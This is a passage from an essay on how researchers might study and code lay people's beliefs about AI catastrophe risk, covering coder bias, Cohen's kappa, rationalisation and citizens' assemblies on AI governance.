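Frightened people must hold some of the same misconceptions as doubters. About a third of Americans thought that programmers write AI's rules, while about 22% told Public First that the risk of destruction was very small or nonexistent. Even if every doubter held that misconception, a third of the people who held it would not be doubters. This estimate is rough because the polls were a year apart and worded differently.

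These invented statements receive the same four codes.

| What a frightened person says | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Every expert says it'll probably kill us." | Factual error | About three quarters of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave less than 25% |
| "I've seen *The Terminator*. I know how this ends." | Faulty inference | A film is evidence of what its writers imagined |
| "Those companies are reckless, so we're doomed." | Faulty inference from a defensible reason | Recklessness makes disaster more likely, not certain |
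| "It broke into a company this summer. The next one will do worse." | Open question | The break-in is on record, but the rest is a forecast |
| "I'd rather we never built it, whatever the odds." | Priority | No fact about AI contradicts it |

Trippenbach and colleagues cite evidence that popular media such as the television series *Black Mirror* influence how the public talks about technology. A fear that began with a film may still be justified, since a bad film can contain a good argument. A coder should check whether the speaker has other grounds for the fear, for example by asking someone who mentions *The Terminator* what the danger is. If they describe a machine that becomes conscious and hates people, that doesn't match the argument that worries safety researchers, which requires neither. The difference matters in practice because someone watching for a hostile machine may feel safe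 with a polite one.

Doubters make the same mistake in reverse. One respondent in 2023 thought that worried people "watch a little too many sci fi movies". Films may well explain why some people worry, but that doesn't show that there is nothing to worry about.

A message for frightened people would also depend on which statements the study counts as errors. A team whose expert model affirms the risk, and whose coders look only at conclusions, would find nothing to correct in any row of the table, including the claim about every expert. If the team corrected only doubters' errors, its campaign would push opinion in one direction regardless of the evidence.

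### Coders with opinions

The coders' own views about AI catastrophe will affect which inferences they see as faulty. Morgan and Fischhoff describe a robust finding that people overestimate how well they understand one another, especially when their backgrounds differ, and they include scientists in this. A safety researcher may therefore be confident but wrong about what a truck driver meant by a remark about robots.

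Reading the code back to the speaker would catch some of these mistakes ("So you think the danger is real but a long way off. Is that right?"). A study could also use one coder who is worried about AI catastrophe and one who is not, and keep each from seeing the other's codes. At Rethink Priorities, the second coder reviewed the first one's work. This takes less work, but a reviewer who has seen a code may be inclined to accept it.

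Researchers can measure how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose that a worried coder finds errors in 40 of 100 statements and a sceptical coder in 20, and that 18 statements are on both lists. They agree on those 18 and on the 58 that neither marked, which makes 76%. But coders who marked 40% and 20% of the statements at random would agree on

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56

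of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the remaining distance that the coders covered:

(0.76 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.45.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.45 is mediocre. The worried coder marked 22 statements as errors that the sceptic passed, while the sceptic marked only two that the worried coder passed, so their opinions have probably influenced the coding. The safest course is to report as errors only the 18 statements that both marked, and to publish the 24 disputed ones word for word so that readers can judge them. This can't remove a prejudice that both coders share, such as the belief that a claim about money is off the subject.

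### Respectable reasons for comfortable beliefs

People may also deny a danger because it is unpleasant to think about, or because admitting it would be to their disadvantage, and then find a respectable reason for doing so. Rethink Priorities warns that the reasons people gave may be rationalisations, and that some respondents might keep objecting even if somebody answered their stated objection. A study that classifies doubts by their stated reasons could therefore count a lot of wishful thinking as reasonable doubt.

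A study can detect some faulty reasoning without knowing people's motives. A smoker who says that his grandfather smoked and lived to 90 may be telling the truth, but it doesn't follow that smoking is safe, and a coder can mark that inference as faulty. Asking whether people also distrust companies' reassurances can identify those who distrust companies only when the news is bad. If someone dismisses a warning because its source has a financial interest, the interviewer can ask whether the risk would seem any bigger if the same warning came from a scientist with no shares. Someone who says no and offers a different reason, then another when that one is also removed, is probably not relying on any of them.

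Someone who always answers "I'd need to see more evidence" would still be counted as having a reasonable doubt. So would someone who had learned a careful argument from a lobbyist, unless the interviewer asked where it came from. But wanting something to be true doesn't make it false, and people who fear AI catastrophe have motives too, such as belonging to a movement or getting attention. The coder should judge whether the reason supports the belief. The study should report separately whether the speaker would drop the belief if the reason failed.

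### Who decides what counts as an error?

The hardest objection to meet comes from Wynne, who argued that people take up scientific knowledge according to how far they trust the institutions behind it, and that this trust depends on their social relationships and identities. If so, a doubt about AI catastrophe may be mostly about how AI companies have treated the speaker's trade or town. Taking the doubt out of its interview and giving it one of four codes would lose that meaning, even if every code were fair. Researchers would also still choose the subject, the codes and the experts, while lay people supplied the data.

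The procedure meets part of this. It has codes for open questions and priorities, so a person can disagree with experts without being coded as wrong, and it treats judgements about institutions as claims worth examining. Researchers could add a code for statements that answer a different question from the one asked, and report the count as a finding, for example if 40 out of 100 people talked about jobs when asked about extinction.

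But the study would still begin with the researchers' question. Better coding can't fix that, because coding starts after the question is chosen. For lay people to have any say in the question, they have to be involved earlier, while the researchers are still drawing the expert model.

### Letting lay people redraw the expert model

The usual way to involve the public is a citizens' panel, also called a jury or an assembly. Organisers choose members by lot, and the members are briefed by experts, question them, discuss the subject and write recommendations. Advocates often give experts and the public different roles. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* holds that experts can tell us "what's possible" but the public has to decide what is desirable. Wynne would object that an account of what is possible can contain a hidden policy choice, as the energy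 models did.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are suited to saying how much risk a society will accept, setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which calls for speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secrecy. Reviewing institutions is the task closest to what the Cumbrian farmers did well, and an assembly could review an AI company's broken safety pledge in the same way.

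So far, citizens' panels have produced almost nothing on AI catastrophe. The most detailed account, EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), describes an assembly that the Swiss technical university held in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people filled in a questionnaire. Of these, 63% said they were concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 81% said they were concerned about malicious uses. The organisers then picked 40 volunteers, who met for four days and wrote 20 proposals under five headings: the role of the state, access and education, work, labels for human creations, and responsible use.

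None of the proposals is about catastrophe. The members came closest in their preamble, where they used the phrase "AI, good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. By the end, they viewed AI more favourably on average.

The members may have considered loss of control and decided that other things mattered more, or the subject may hardly have come up. The main speaker came from the university's own AI centre, and his opening talk covered the history of AI, how it works, the computing power and energy it needs, open models and Swiss projects. The members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they did not feel steered, but people rarely notice when a topic is left out. An audience at Harvard was more worried after listening to Nate Soares, while people in Lausanne were more favourable to AI after hearing from an AI centre. Neither result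 shows what the same people would have thought after hearing both.

Organisers can also rule out an answer by their choice of method. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a Brussels jury in which about 20 residents spent three eight-hour sessions considering an imaginary AI system that would ration electricity during shortages. The organisers used an approach called guidance ethics, in which participants discuss how to introduce a technology well but may not ask whether to use it at all. Pop Stefanija and Heyman conclude that the jury included people whom AI ethics usually ignores, but limited how they could define the problem. Similarly, if the organisers of a panel on AI catastrophe asked only how to reduce the risk, members could not answer that it was too small to bother with.

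Other panels have shown experts what they were leaving out. In Britain, an expert who listened to the 11 members of the public on the People's Panel on AI found it "very humbling" (Connected by Data, 2024). The members asked about education, their jobs and a disabled neighbour, while the specialists had been lost in technical detail. About 150 randomly chosen Europeans took part in a three-month panel on democratic resilience, which covered AI among many other topics. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* lists the themes of their 23 recommendations, and catastrophe is not among them.

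The proposal that comes closest to letting the public question an expert model is one of five designs in a Connected by Data report. The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* summarises it as a "deliberative review of AI summits and scientific reports". A civil-society inquiry goes further by proposing a permanent global assembly, chosen by lot. According to Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026), its members should have access to "the most accurate and appropriately vetted information". Whoever vets that information would strongly influence the result, as whoever draws up the expert model does now.

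A mental-models study could build such a review into its early stages. Before any interviews, researchers would show a lay panel the draft diagram. Panel members could add factors or challenge any arrow, and the experts would then have to produce evidence for that arrow or mark it as a guess. Members could not vote to delete a well-supported arrow, so a mistaken majority belief, such as that programmers write every step, would not override the evidence. Coders would later code the interviews with both the original and revised diagrams, and the researchers would publish both counts.

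If lay people revised the expert model, someone would probably add the motives of the people giving the warning, and the 30 statements about salesmanship in the invented example would then be on topic. A member who had worked in a factory might also challenge the assumption that staff will switch off a system that misbehaves, as the British farm workers challenged the assumption that people could follow the precautions for 2,4,5-T. That change would make the diagram more alarming, so lay revisions would not always move the model towards doubt.

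Researchers could test how much the organisers influence the outcome by running two panels with the same diagram, one briefed mainly by worried experts and the other mainly by sceptical ones. If both panels made the same revision, it would be hard to attribute that revision to the organisers.

A panel can't replace the interviews, however. In Switzerland, only 177 people from the 7,000 addresses (about 2.5%) were willing to give up four days, and they were more likely to have a university education than the people who only filled in the questionnaire. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is a sales pitch or a film plot has little reason to spend two weekends discussing it. The people whose doubts the study most needs to understand will probably throw the invitation away, so an interviewer will have to find them.
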